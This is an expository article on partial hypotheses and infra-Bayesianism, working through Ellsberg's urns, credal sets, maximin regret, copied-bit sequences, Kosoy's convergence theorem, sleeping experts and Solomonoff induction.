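# Partial hypotheses in practice: worked examples of incomplete environment models

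## What a partial hypothesis is

A partial hypothesis is a model of an environment that fixes some features of what will happen and leaves the others open, without assigning probabilities to the open part. One example, about the next ball drawn from an urn, is that the urn holds 100 balls, of which between 30 and 70 are red and the rest black, with nothing known about how the number of red balls came about. Another is that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, with nothing known about the other bits. A complete hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, so it would have to specify a single probability of drawing red from the urn and a probability for every bit of the sequence.

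Economists call the uncertainty about the open part Knightian, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can measure. Philosophers and statisticians have long represented it by sets of probability distributions. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy used such sets as the hypotheses of a learning agent, first calling them incomplete models and then, with Alexander Appel, developing a broader theory called infra-Bayesianism. Her motive was AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. She wanted mathematical guarantees for agents in environments too complicated for them to model fully.

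### Why the true environment is missing from the list

A Bayesian learner starts from a list of complete hypotheses and a prior, which gives each a weight. Every observation shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave it a high probability. If the true environment is on the list with any weight above zero, the learning problem is realizable. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions then implies that the learner's predictions come to match the true probabilities, as long as the learner keeps to one way of acting.

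Without that premise, the theorem guarantees nothing. An introductory post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes one learner in several worlds. The learner watches a series of coin flips, assumes that they are independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and treats all biases as equally likely. Its forecast is then Laplace's rule of succession: after n flips with h heads, the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2. It misses the pattern, but no biased coin would do better. If the flips instead come in blocks of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), then at the end of every long block the rule gives a probability near 2/3 to the outcome that filled the block, which does not occur at all in the next one. The forecast keeps swinging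 forever, and more data does not help, because every hypothesis the learner considers is a biased coin.

Kosoy and her co-authors consider it normal for the true environment to be missing from an agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025) observe in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states. Kosoy (2017) adds in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a forecaster takes more time to run than any hypothesis it consults, so a realizable environment has to be simpler than the forecaster. The real world also contains the agent, and an agent cannot hold a perfect model of itself. Kosoy said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that nobody can give you a reliable prediction of your next action, because you might hear it and do the opposite.

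Other agents cause the same difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who know the game but not each other's strategies. Each assumes the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that does well against every member of the class may lie outside the class, and a player who adopts it makes the other's assumption false. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class that contains a strategy that learns to do well against every member. Kosoy and Pathak consider this problem still open.

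A reader commenting on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* pointed out a gap in the argument from computation: learning which hypothesis is true need not require the power to compute what it predicts. Suppose every network is labelled by one of two rules, and the learner must find out which. The first gives the size of the network's largest group of mutually linked points, and the second gives the size of its largest group of mutually unlinked points. Both numbers are hard to compute in general. But the learner can identify the rule by asking for the label of a network in which all n points are linked, which is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied in the same thread that the example is valid but contrived. They added that, outside such cases, people rarely find a class that is feasible to learn but infeasible to evaluate, and that nobody could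 write down a learnable class that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right as a judgement about practice, though it is not a theorem. The case for partial hypotheses requires only that a designer cannot count on having listed the truth.

### Two older guarantees and their limits

Learning theory had two standard ways of stating what a good learner achieves. In the realizable setting, the designer assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true one. A Bayesian learner then finds the true hypothesis in a time that depends on its prior weight. After that, as Kosoy's 2017 paper stresses, the learner's forecasts become reliable arbitrarily far ahead. An agent can use such forecasts to plan for the long term, but their reliability depends entirely on the designer's assumption.

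In the unrealizable or agnostic setting, the designer assumes nothing about the environment and asks only that the learner do about as well, in the long run, as the best hypothesis or strategy on its list. Such guarantees mostly cover short-term prediction, where the learner can test a new forecast at every step. A learner that forecasts a thousand steps ahead has to wait a thousand steps for each result and runs out of data.

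The agnostic approach is even harder for agents that act. In reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change the situation it faces next, Kosoy and Pathak report that the agnostic problem is usually intractable however much computing power the learner has, because the learner would need too many observations. Agnostic guarantees do exist for bandit problems, a simpler setting where the agent chooses repeatedly among fixed actions, when the list of strategies is short. These guarantees weaken as the list grows and fail for many infinite lists.

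One compromise researchers have tried lets the guarantee weaken in proportion to the distance between the real environment and the nearest model. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a model that is about equally accurate everywhere, while realistic approximations tend to be good in some regions and break down in others. Another compromise assumes that the environment is ergodic, roughly that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy replied on AXRP that everything does settle down eventually, at the heat death of the universe, but that the interesting things happen before then.

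### Incomplete models and infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's 2017 paper studied a setting between these two. A very complex environment may still have some simple features, and a forecaster should at least capture those. She defined an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, containing every distribution that has a given feature. She called the resulting problem partially realizable, because the environment must conform to one of the forecaster's models, and partially unrealizable, because anything that model allows may happen, including deliberate attempts to defeat the forecaster.

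Her main theorem is that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that is true. Many incomplete models can be true of the same sequence, unlike complete hypotheses, of which only one can be true. The proof uses an imaginary betting market, a technique from earlier work on logical induction. Each incomplete model is assigned gamblers who profit if the model is true and the forecast doesn't reflect it. The market's prices leave the gamblers as a group no net profit, so the forecast can't keep departing from a true model. The theorem is more general than Blackwell and Dubins's, but it gives a weaker sense of convergence. Kosoy was then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. The institute announced the paper in MIRI's *New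 paper* (2018), presenting the result as a way to predict environments at least as complex as the agent itself.

In August 2020, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy, extended the idea from forecasters, which only observe, to agents that also act. The two had planned a short summary of Kosoy's earlier posts on incomplete models, but found that the details did not work and ended up with a larger theory. Its mathematical core was older. The philosopher Isaac Levi had introduced the term "credal set", Peter Walley had built a general theory of imprecise probability on such sets, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had derived the matching decision rule from axioms about preferences. Kosoy told AXRP that she had read little of this literature when she began, and that the new part was connecting it with reinforcement learning.

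In the 2024 master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hebrew University of Jerusalem), Kosoy then worked out the case of repeated choices in which each action has an unknown credal set of outcomes. Appel and Kosoy renamed these problems robust bandits in 2025.

### Credal sets and Ellsberg's urns

A credal set is a nonempty set of probability distributions that is closed and convex. Convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means that it contains the limits of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* pictures a credal set as a committee, with each distribution as one committee member's opinion. When there are only two outcomes, a distribution is a single number and a credal set is an interval. For the urn with 30 to 70 red balls, the chance of red ranges over the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. A complete hypothesis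 is a credal set with only one distribution.

Given a credal set K and a quantity f that depends on the outcome, the lower expectation of f is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it:

L_K(f) = min over P in K of E_P(f)

An agent following the maximin rule chooses the action with the largest lower expectation of reward. That lower expectation is the maximin value.

Kosoy's thesis introduces both through a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is a given colour, and subjects say what each of the four tickets is worth to them. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but value either ticket on urn II less than either ticket on urn I.

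No prior reproduces these answers. If an agent gives red a probability q in urn II, the red ticket is worth 100q dollars and the black ticket 100(1 − q), so together they are worth $100 whatever q is. The same holds for urn I. So at least one ticket on urn II must be worth $50 or more, and at least one ticket on urn I must be worth $50 or less. If the agent instead has the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 for red in urn II, the red ticket's lower expectation is $30, because the lowest chance of red is 0.3. The black ticket's is also $30, because the highest chance of red is 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for black. The two values now add up to $60, while the tickets on urn I stay at $50 each.

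A prior of one half and the interval around one half therefore lead to different choices. An agent with the prior buys a red ticket on urn II for $40, because it expects to gain $10. An agent with the interval and the maximin rule declines, because its lower expectation is a loss of $10. It declines the black ticket at $40 for the same reason. But it buys both tickets together for $80, since exactly one of them will pay $100. Lower expectations do not add up the way ordinary expectations do, because the worst case for red and the worst case for black require different contents of the urn and cannot both occur.

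The agent can also use this fact by tossing a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. If the contents of the urn cannot depend on how the coin lands, the agent's expected payment is half of 100q plus half of 100(1 − q), which is $50 for every q. According to the thesis, a random choice can be strictly better than any fixed one under a credal set, which never happens under a single prior. The values below, in dollars, show how the worth of each option depends on what the agent knows.

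| Chance of red | Red ticket | Black ticket | Coin picks the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| between 0.55 and 0.65 | 55 | 35 | 50 |
| between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The last row is a partial hypothesis that is always true and gives no information about the urn. Widening a credal set makes the hypothesis less likely to be wrong, but also less useful for choosing an action.

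When Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the idea of putting a prior over the interval and averaging, Kosoy answered that an average of distributions is another distribution, which makes definite predictions about things the agent wanted to leave open. Suppose somebody refills the urn with 30 to 70 red balls before each of 1,000 draws. An agent that averages afresh each time gives red an independent chance of one half on every draw, so it is almost certain that it will see between 400 and 600 red balls. But if the person filling the urn puts in 30 red balls every time, about 300 will turn up, and the agent gave 300 or fewer a probability below one in a billion billion billion. The agent could instead treat the mixture as unknown but constant, which makes 300 red balls unsurprising. Then it is in the same position as the learner with the biased coins, and a mixture that changes in long blocks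 will mislead it. The interval assumes neither that red has an independent chance of one half on each draw nor that the mixture stays constant.

The choices of Ellsberg's subjects only weakly support maximin as a rule of reason, since people may simply be making a mistake about urn II. A Bayesian could also model an urn. The example is useful because it shows the rule at work in the simplest possible case. The better reason for using sets, which comes from learning theory, is that in a rich environment every prior an agent can compute may be wrong about the open part.

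### Why the set can be closed and convex

Someone might know that urn II holds either exactly 30 or exactly 70 red balls. That is a set of two distributions, and it is not convex because it lacks the mixtures in between. Adding those mixtures doesn't affect the maximin rule, because a decision's expected reward under a mixture is a weighted average of its expected rewards under the two distributions, which is never below the smaller of them. For example, the red ticket is worth $30 with 30 red balls and $70 with 70, so it is worth $50 under an even mixture, and the minimum stays at $30. Adding limits of distributions cannot lower the minimum either, provided reward depends continuously on the outcome. Kosoy's thesis concludes that a set and its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set containing it, are equivalent for all practical purposes.

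The equivalence holds for a single decision, and in a repeated problem that decision is the choice of a whole policy. If the urn keeps the same contents over 100 draws, the convex hull contains mixtures of two histories, one with 30 red balls throughout and one with 70 throughout, but no history in which the contents switch halfway. An agent that lets the number of red balls vary within the interval from draw to draw is using a weaker hypothesis that allows switching, so it cannot learn from early draws which urn it has. Some regularities, such as the independence of successive coin flips, also lose most of their content in the convex hull.

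### Nature, consistent environments and regret

When an agent chooses repeatedly, a partial hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(a) to each action a. An environment is consistent with H if, after every history of actions and outcomes and for every action a, the distribution from which it draws the next outcome lies in H(a). Appel and Kosoy do not require the distribution to stay the same from round to round. It may drift, or react to what the agent did before. Whatever selects it goes by the name of nature. The maximin value of the hypothesis, with r(a, o) for the reward when action a meets outcome o, is

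V_H = max over a of min over P in H(a) of E_P(r(a, o))

Regret over T rounds is the shortfall of the learner's expected total reward against T times this value, where H is the true partial hypothesis:

R_T = T · V_H − E(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T)

The learner knows which hypotheses are on its list but not which one is true. Kosoy and Pathak compute regret against whatever nature does, while Appel and Kosoy take the largest regret over all consistent environments. If a learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, its average regret per round approaches zero.

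Suppose the true hypothesis is that the chance of red lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and the agent takes one free ticket per round for 100 rounds. The red ticket has the largest lower expectation, $55, so the benchmark is $5,500. A learner that does not know this tries each colour ten times and then stays with red. If the chance of red is 0.55 throughout, its expected total is 10 · 45 + 90 · 55 = $5,400, a regret of $100. The definition also lets nature fill the urn after seeing which ticket the agent holds, so black could pay only $35 on average. The expected total would then fall to $5,300 and the regret would rise to $200, the maximum for this learner. If the chance of red is 0.65 throughout, the expected total is 10 · 35 + 90 · 65 = $6,200, and the regret is negative.

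The maximin value is a lower benchmark than the one other theories use, which is the best single action in hindsight. Choosing that action in advance would require knowing what nature was going to do. Appel and Kosoy chose the lower benchmark partly because, in a known family of problems, regret against the best action must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. That result does not apply to guarantees against the maximin value.

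Diffractor and Vanessa use the nickname Murphy for the opponent who chooses the worst case, here by filling the urn to spite the agent. Kosoy's thesis explains this opponent as a mathematical expression of caution about the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities. The definitions don't assume that the world is hostile. A lower expectation is a lower bound on the average payoff. If the urn happens to contain 60 red balls, an agent that holds a red ticket worth "at least $30" collects $60 on average.

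A good learner also does better than its vaguest true hypothesis guarantees. In an urn with a steady 60 red balls, the hypotheses "between 0.3 and 0.7" and "between 0.55 and 0.65" are both true. With only the red and black tickets to choose from, the first has a maximin value of $30 and the second $55. A learner with both on its list and low regret against each must average about $55 or better, because low regret against a true hypothesis keeps its average from falling far below that hypothesis's maximin value. Appel and Kosoy state the general result that low regret on every hypothesis in the list implies an average reward close to or above the highest maximin value among the true ones.

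### Updating on an observation

Diffractor and Vanessa show with a small example that an agent can abandon its own best plan if it learns from an observation in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in a credal set. Infra-Bayesianism uses something more general than credal sets for this reason.

A fair coin falls, the agent sees it, and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In another, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which environment it is in. Before the coin falls, the plan without randomizing that has the highest worst-case average is to always say "tails". It averages 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the side that shows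 would average 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

Now the coin shows heads. Both environments gave heads the same probability, so Bayes' rule rules out neither. Saying "heads" earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" earns the reverse, so the worst case is 0 either way. The agent is now indifferent between two answers that it ranked clearly before the update. The update discarded what the agent's plan would have earned had the coin shown tails, which was 0.5 in expectation in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Infra-Bayesianism fixes this by storing that amount with each distribution, along with the probability the distribution gave to what the agent saw. Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses its whole policy before the first observation, because it never has this problem.

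## Sequences in which only some bits follow a rule

The standard worked example of a partial hypothesis is a sequence of paired bits in which the first bit of each pair may be anything and the second repeats it. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) imagined a sequence that follows this rule but that no program can compute, and remarked that any child would soon spot the pattern and predict the second bits perfectly. It was an open question whether Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that averages over all computable hypotheses, would spot it too. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that the answer depends on a technical detail in how the predictor is defined. Kosoy opened her 2017 paper with the same sequence.

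Hutter counts the bits from 1, so the odd-numbered bits are free and the even-numbered bits are copied. Kosoy counts from 0, so in her formulas the copied bits have odd numbers. A sequence that obeys the rule might begin 00 11 11 00 11. The free bits could be coin flips, the binary digits of pi, or the choices of someone trying to make the forecaster's predictions fail.

Diffractor and Vanessa use a simpler variant, "every other bit is a 0". If the zeros are in the even positions, a sequence might begin 10 00 10 10. A forecaster can predict these even bits without looking at the past, whereas under the copying rule it has to look one bit back.

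### The rule as a credal set

Kosoy's paper gives a general form for hypotheses of this kind. It consists of a list I of positions and, for each position n on the list, a rule K_n that turns the first n − 1 bits into a probability for each value of bit n. Positions that are not on the list have no rule. Let P(y) be the probability that a distribution P gives to sequences beginning with the string y, and let yb be the string y followed by the bit b. The hypothesis is then the set

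M = { P : P(yb) = P(y) · K_n(b | y) for every n in I, every string y of n − 1 bits, and b = 0 or 1 }

For the copying rule, I contains the even numbers, and K_n(b | y) is 1 if b equals the last bit of y and 0 otherwise. For the variant, I is the same and K_n(0 | y) is 1 for every y. A rule can also be probabilistic, such as a noisy copy that is correct with probability 0.9. The equations don't constrain the free bits, so those bits may depend on one another and on everything before them.

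With two pairs, the four bits can form 16 strings, and the copying rule allows four of them, one for each choice of the two free bits. The table gives the probabilities of the allowed strings under two distributions in the set and under an even mixture of them. In distribution A, the free bits are independent fair coin flips. In distribution B, bit 1 is a fair coin flip and bit 3 is always its opposite.

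| String | A | B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 00 11 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 11 00 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 11 11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| each of the other twelve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture gives the twelve forbidden strings probability 0 because both A and B do, so each copied bit still matches its free bit with certainty. The two free bits differ with probability 0.75 under the mixture, compared with 0.5 under A and 1 under B. The hypothesis does not constrain how the free bits relate, so the mixture also belongs to the set.

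Mixtures of distributions that satisfy a probabilistic rule also satisfy it, though checking this takes more than looking for zeros. Suppose the rule is that bit 2 is 1 with probability 0.9 whenever bit 1 is 1. If one distribution gives bit 1 a 0.2 chance of being 1 and another gives it 0.6, they give the string 11 probabilities of 0.18 and 0.54. In their even mixture, bit 1 is 1 with probability 0.4 and the string 11 has probability 0.36, which is again 0.9 times 0.4. In general, every condition in the definition of M is a linear equation in P, so averages and limits of solutions are also solutions. The set is therefore closed and convex, which makes it a credal set. Kosoy proves this for much more general observations than bits, provided that the rules vary continuously with the past.

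In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) describes such hypotheses by an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. Before a free bit, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Before a copied bit, it shrinks to a single number, the value of the free bit being copied. This form also allows rules that apply only after certain bits, as in "after two 1s in a row comes a 0". The conditions become linear inequalities, and mixtures of allowed distributions are still allowed.

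### What an agent can secure by betting

Suppose that before each bit the agent may either name its value or pass. A right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and passing gains nothing. Before a copied bit, the agent can repeat the bit it has just seen and be certain to gain 1. Before a free bit, naming either value has a lower expectation of −1, because the set contains distributions in which the free bit is certain to be the other value. Choosing the value by a fair coin toss raises the lower expectation to 0, the same as passing. Over 100 pairs, the agent can therefore guarantee a gain of 100 by repeating every copied bit and passing on every free bit. If it named "1" before every free bit instead of passing, its total could fall to 0.

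If the agent has to bet on a copied bit before seeing the free bit, the copied bit is as uncertain as the free one, but a bet that the two will match is still certain to win. The same is true of a pair of tickets, one that pays 1 if bit 1 is 1 and another that pays 1 if bit 2 is 0. Each has a lower expectation of 0, but exactly one of them will pay, so together they are worth 1, just as the two tickets on Ellsberg's second urn were worth more together than separately.

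With slightly better odds, the agent can gain something even on the free bits. Let a correct guess on a free bit pay 1.1, while a wrong one still costs 1. If the agent names "1" with probability p, and the free bit is 1 with probability q, the agent's expected gain is

2.1 · [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − 1

The expression in brackets is the chance of being right. With a fair coin (p = ½), this chance is ½ for every q, so the agent secures 0.05 on average. For any other p, the worst case is a free bit that always takes the value the agent names less often. With p = 0.6, the agent is then right only 40% of the time and its lower expectation is −0.16. The agent secures a positive amount only if p lies between about 0.476 and 0.524.

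Over 100 pairs, the agent now earns 105 on average, of which 5 comes from the free bits. That 5 is only an expected value, and about three times in ten the agent will guess fewer than 48 of the 100 free bits correctly and lose money on them.

The calculation also assumes that the free bit cannot depend on how the coin lands. If it can, every guess may be wrong, and the agent does better to pass. If it can depend on the coin only with probability e, the lower expectation is 0.05 − 1.05e, which is positive when e is below 1/21, or a little under 5%. Diffractor and Vanessa consider it too strong, for a general theory, to assume that an agent has random bits that the rest of the environment cannot read. They treat a random number generator as a part of the environment that may be biased, insecure or missing. The agent can still use a coin, but its partial hypothesis has to specify that the coin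 is fair and secret.

Now suppose that the agent can bet only on "1", at the same odds of 1.1 to 1. The expected gain is 2.1q − 1, which is −1 if the free bit is always 0. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet only halves the expected loss in that case. The agent cannot guarantee a gain, so it declines. A Bayesian whose only hypothesis is that the free bits are independent fair coin flips expects to gain 0.05 and accepts every time. Over 1,000 free bits, this Bayesian gains 50 on average if the bits are fair and loses 1,000 if they are all 0. The maximin agent gives up the possible gain to avoid the possible loss. The copying rule gives no reason to prefer either choice, because it contains no information about the free bits. The maximin rule favors caution, and a reader who thinks fair bits far more plausible than a run of zeros will object to the forgone gain.

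### Kosoy's convergence theorem

An agent that makes these bets already knows the copying rule. The forecaster in Kosoy's 2017 theorem has to learn which rules hold, starting from a countable list H of partial hypotheses. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are only countably many computer programs, so H can include every rule of this kind that a program can compute.

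After each string y of n observations, the forecaster issues a forecast F_n(y), which is a probability distribution over whole sequences beginning with y. Let M_n(y) be the set of distributions that the hypothesis M still allows after y. For the copying rule, these are the distributions over sequences that begin with y and whose remaining copied bits all match. The theorem is that there is a single forecaster F such that, for every M in H and every distribution P in M,

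d_n(F_n(x_1…x_n), M_n(x_1…x_n)) → 0 as n → ∞

for every sequence x except for some that have total probability 0 under P. In words, the forecast comes arbitrarily close to every hypothesis on the list that is true. The distance from a forecast to a set is its distance to the nearest member, so the forecast doesn't have to settle on any one distribution. Its probabilities for the free bits may keep changing forever.

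The distance d_n is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares two distributions by their expected values for quantities that do not change too sharply between similar sequences. Kosoy rescales it at each step. In her version of the pairs example, two sequences are at distance 1 if they first differ in the next bit, ½ if they first differ in the bit after that, then ¼, and so on. Without the rescaling, the theorem would be trivial, since any two sequences that share a long enough beginning would count as almost identical.

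The theorem holds even if the free bits depend on the forecasts. Suppose that nature gives every free bit the value that the forecaster considers less likely. Each forecast depends only on the bits so far, so this procedure generates a single sequence, which obeys the copying rule. The distribution that gives this sequence probability 1 is therefore in M, and the theorem applies to it. The forecaster will never give the actual value of a free bit a probability above ½, but its forecasts of the copied bits will still converge to the right values.

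Several partial hypotheses can be true at once because credal sets can overlap. For example, the sequence 00 00 00… satisfies both the copying rule and the rule that every even bit is 0. Each rule alone leaves the odd bits free, but together they determine every bit, since each odd bit must equal the 0 that follows it. As the forecast approaches both hypotheses, it therefore comes to predict the odd bits too. If the forecaster gives probability 0.99 to the next pair matching and 0.99 to the second bit of that pair being 0, it must give at least 0.98 to the first bit being 0.

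The guarantee covers only true hypotheses, and a single mismatched pair makes the copying rule false. A designer can allow for this by adding, for every number N, the hypothesis that copying holds from pair N onwards. The list is still countable, and any sequence with finitely many mismatches satisfies one of the added hypotheses.

Kosoy also derives what the theorem implies for pairs further ahead. For any fixed number k, the probability that the forecast gives to a match in the pair k places after the next one tends to 1. This is true both for forecasts issued between pairs and for those issued in the middle of a pair. Her definition of distance implies a numerical bound. If a forecast issued between pairs is at distance d from the copying hypothesis, it gives a mismatch k places after the next pair a probability of at most

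(1 + 2^(2k+1)) · d

If d is 0.001, the bound is 0.003 for the next pair and 0.033 for the pair two places after it. Five places after the next pair, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. As d shrinks, the bound becomes useful for more pairs, but never for all future pairs. Kosoy explains that the choice of metric roughly determines how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable, and a different choice may require a different forecaster.

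This makes the convergence weaker than in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. For example, a forecaster could, after n pairs, give each future pair an independent chance of 1 − 1/n of matching. After 1,000 pairs, it would give probability 0.999 to a match in the next pair and about 0.99 to matches in all of the next ten. Its forecasts converge to the copying hypothesis, as Kosoy's theorem requires, but it always gives probability 0 to the rule holding forever. A Bayesian with the true complete hypothesis on its list would eventually become almost certain that the rule will hold forever.

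Kosoy's proof treats the forecasts as prices in an imaginary betting market. It uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist, but this is not a practical way to compute them. Kosoy's result also gives no rate of convergence. Kusum has since bounded the total error for hypotheses with computable intervals, using a method related to Solomonoff induction as the forecaster.

### Forecasting only the next bit

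An older method is enough if a forecaster has to predict only the next bit. The copying hypothesis allows exactly one probability before a copied bit and any probability from 0 to 1 before a free bit, so no forecast for a free bit can conflict with it. It therefore amounts to what learning theory calls an expert, a source of forecasts, but one that gives a probability only at some positions. Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, studied experts that may abstain, which they called specialists. A specialist is said to be awake on the rounds when it gives a forecast and asleep on the rest. Kosoy notes that her example reduces to this setting when only the next observation matters, and so does any other hypothesis with rules at a fixed list of positions, at least if there are finitely many possible observations.

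One of the algorithms of Freund and colleagues adapts Bayes' rule. The learner gives each specialist a weight and predicts with the weighted average of the awake specialists' forecasts. After seeing the outcome, it updates the awake specialists' weights by Bayes' rule, keeping their total the same, and leaves the sleeping specialists' weights unchanged.

Suppose there are two specialists, each with a weight of ½. One is awake only for copied bits and always gives a match a probability of 1. The other is always awake and gives each value a probability of ½. On the free bits, only the second is awake, so the learner forecasts ½ and the weights don't change. On the first copied bit, the learner gives the right value a probability of 0.75, the average of 1 and ½. The copying specialist's weight then rises to 2/3, and to 4/5 after the next copied bit. The learner's probabilities for the right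 value on the first four copied bits are 0.75, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94.

Freund and colleagues measure a forecast's loss by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Their bound implies that, on the rounds when a given specialist is awake, the learner's total loss exceeds the specialist's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the specialist's starting weight. If the copying rule is true, the copying specialist's loss is zero. With 1,000 specialists of equal starting weight, the learner's total loss on the copied bits is therefore at most ln 1,000, about 6.9. Each time the learner gives the right value a probability of ½ or less, it loses at least ln 2, about 0.69, so this can happen on at most nine copied bits, however long the sequence is and whatever the free bits are. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this guarantee provides an explicit numerical bound and a simple algorithm.

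*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives a similar guarantee for a broad class of other ways to measure loss. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), which applies the method to weather forecasts, gives a convenient explanation of why sleeping does no harm. It assigns each sleeping expert the weighted average of the awake experts' forecasts. That average is also the learner's own forecast, so the expert and the learner have the same loss on those rounds, and only the rounds when the expert is awake affect the comparison. In the pairs example, this means filling in the free bits with the learner's own forecasts.

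The reduction covers only part of what Kosoy's forecaster can do. Before a pair begins, the copying specialist is asleep, and a learner that forecasts one bit at a time assigns no probability to the pair matching. In the sequence 00 00 00…, the specialists for copying and for zeros in the even positions both sleep before every odd bit, so the learner has no guarantee on those bits, even though the two rules together imply that they are all 0. These specialists also cannot represent a rule that fixes only a property of the next observation, such as whether it is an odd number.

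## Whether a predictor built from complete hypotheses finds a partial rule

One objection to partial hypotheses is that a Bayesian does not need them to find the copying rule. If the learner's list of complete hypotheses is rich enough, many of them will contain the rule, and the data should favour those. The list used in Solomonoff induction covers everything a computer program can generate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes the method as a "universal pattern detector", on the assumption that a computable process generates the data. A forum post by cousin_it (2018), *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, claimed that Solomonoff induction picks up any computable regularity, even if half of the bits are hard to predict. The author withdrew the post after Kosoy asked for a proof in the comments.

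### How free bits interfere with the rule

Suppose a Bayesian learner has only two hypotheses and gives them equal weight. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, all bits are independent and fair. Under the biased copying hypothesis, each free bit is independently 0 with probability 0.9, and the copied bit after it has the same value. The actual sequence is 11 11 11…, so the copying rule holds in every pair.

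The fair-coin hypothesis gives each pair a probability of 0.25. The biased copying hypothesis gives it 0.1, because it gives the free bit 0.1 and the copied bit 1. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of fair coins by 2.5. After ten pairs, the odds are about 9,500 to 1 against the biased copying hypothesis, which is the only one that contains the true rule. The learner gives the correct copied bit a probability of 0.58 in the first pair, 0.54 in the second and 0.52 in the third, and this probability keeps falling towards ½.

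Whether the learner finds the copying rule depends on the free bits, even though the rule doesn't constrain them. A pair 00 multiplies the odds in favour of the biased copying hypothesis by 3.6, and a pair 11 multiplies them by 0.4. In the long run, the learner finds the rule if fewer than about 58% of the free bits are 1, and loses it if more are. Kosoy described the general problem in the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), explaining that if no hypothesis captures how the free bits behave, a Bayesian may fail to converge even on the bits that follow a rule.

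Adding a third hypothesis, in which the free bits are fair coin flips and the other bits copy them, would fix this example. It gives every matching pair a probability of ½, twice what the fair-coin hypothesis gives, whatever values the free bits take. But Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on logical induction, pointed out in the comments on cousin_it's post that a longer list of hypotheses can also make things worse.

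Suppose the learner also considers a hypothesis that predicts every free and copied bit correctly, except that in every fourth pair it gives a match a probability of only 0.1. Compared with copying with fair free bits, this hypothesis gains a factor of 2 on each free bit, or 16 over four pairs, and loses a factor of 10 on the one bad forecast. Its odds grow by a factor of 1.6 every four pairs, so its weight approaches 1. The learner then keeps giving a mismatch a probability of about 0.9 in every fourth pair, although none ever occurs.

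A learner can also fail to learn a rule that it initially gives a probability of one half. In an example by cousin_it, one hypothesis is that all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair, and the other is that all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are fair. The sequence is 00 00 00…, and both hypotheses predict each pair equally well, so they are equally probable again after every pair. Within a pair, the odd 0 comes first and doubles the odds of the hypothesis that even bits are fair. The learner therefore gives the even bit in every pair a 2/3 probability of being 0.

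Garrabrant argued that whether a mixture avoids such failures depends on which hypotheses its class contains, not on how a Bayesian combines them. In his example, the class lacks a corrected version of the successful hypothesis, one that makes the same forecasts for the free bits but gives every match a probability of 1. If it were included, the corrected version would gain a factor of 10 on the original every four pairs and soon outweigh it. So the objection holds only if the class contains a corrected version of every hypothesis that predicts the free bits well.

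### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed his predictor in the 1960s as a general method for predicting sequences. Suppose coin flips supply the program for a universal computer, one that can run any program. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program of k bits has probability 2^(−k), so short programs count for more. After x, the predictor gives probability M(x1)/M(x) that the next bit is 1.

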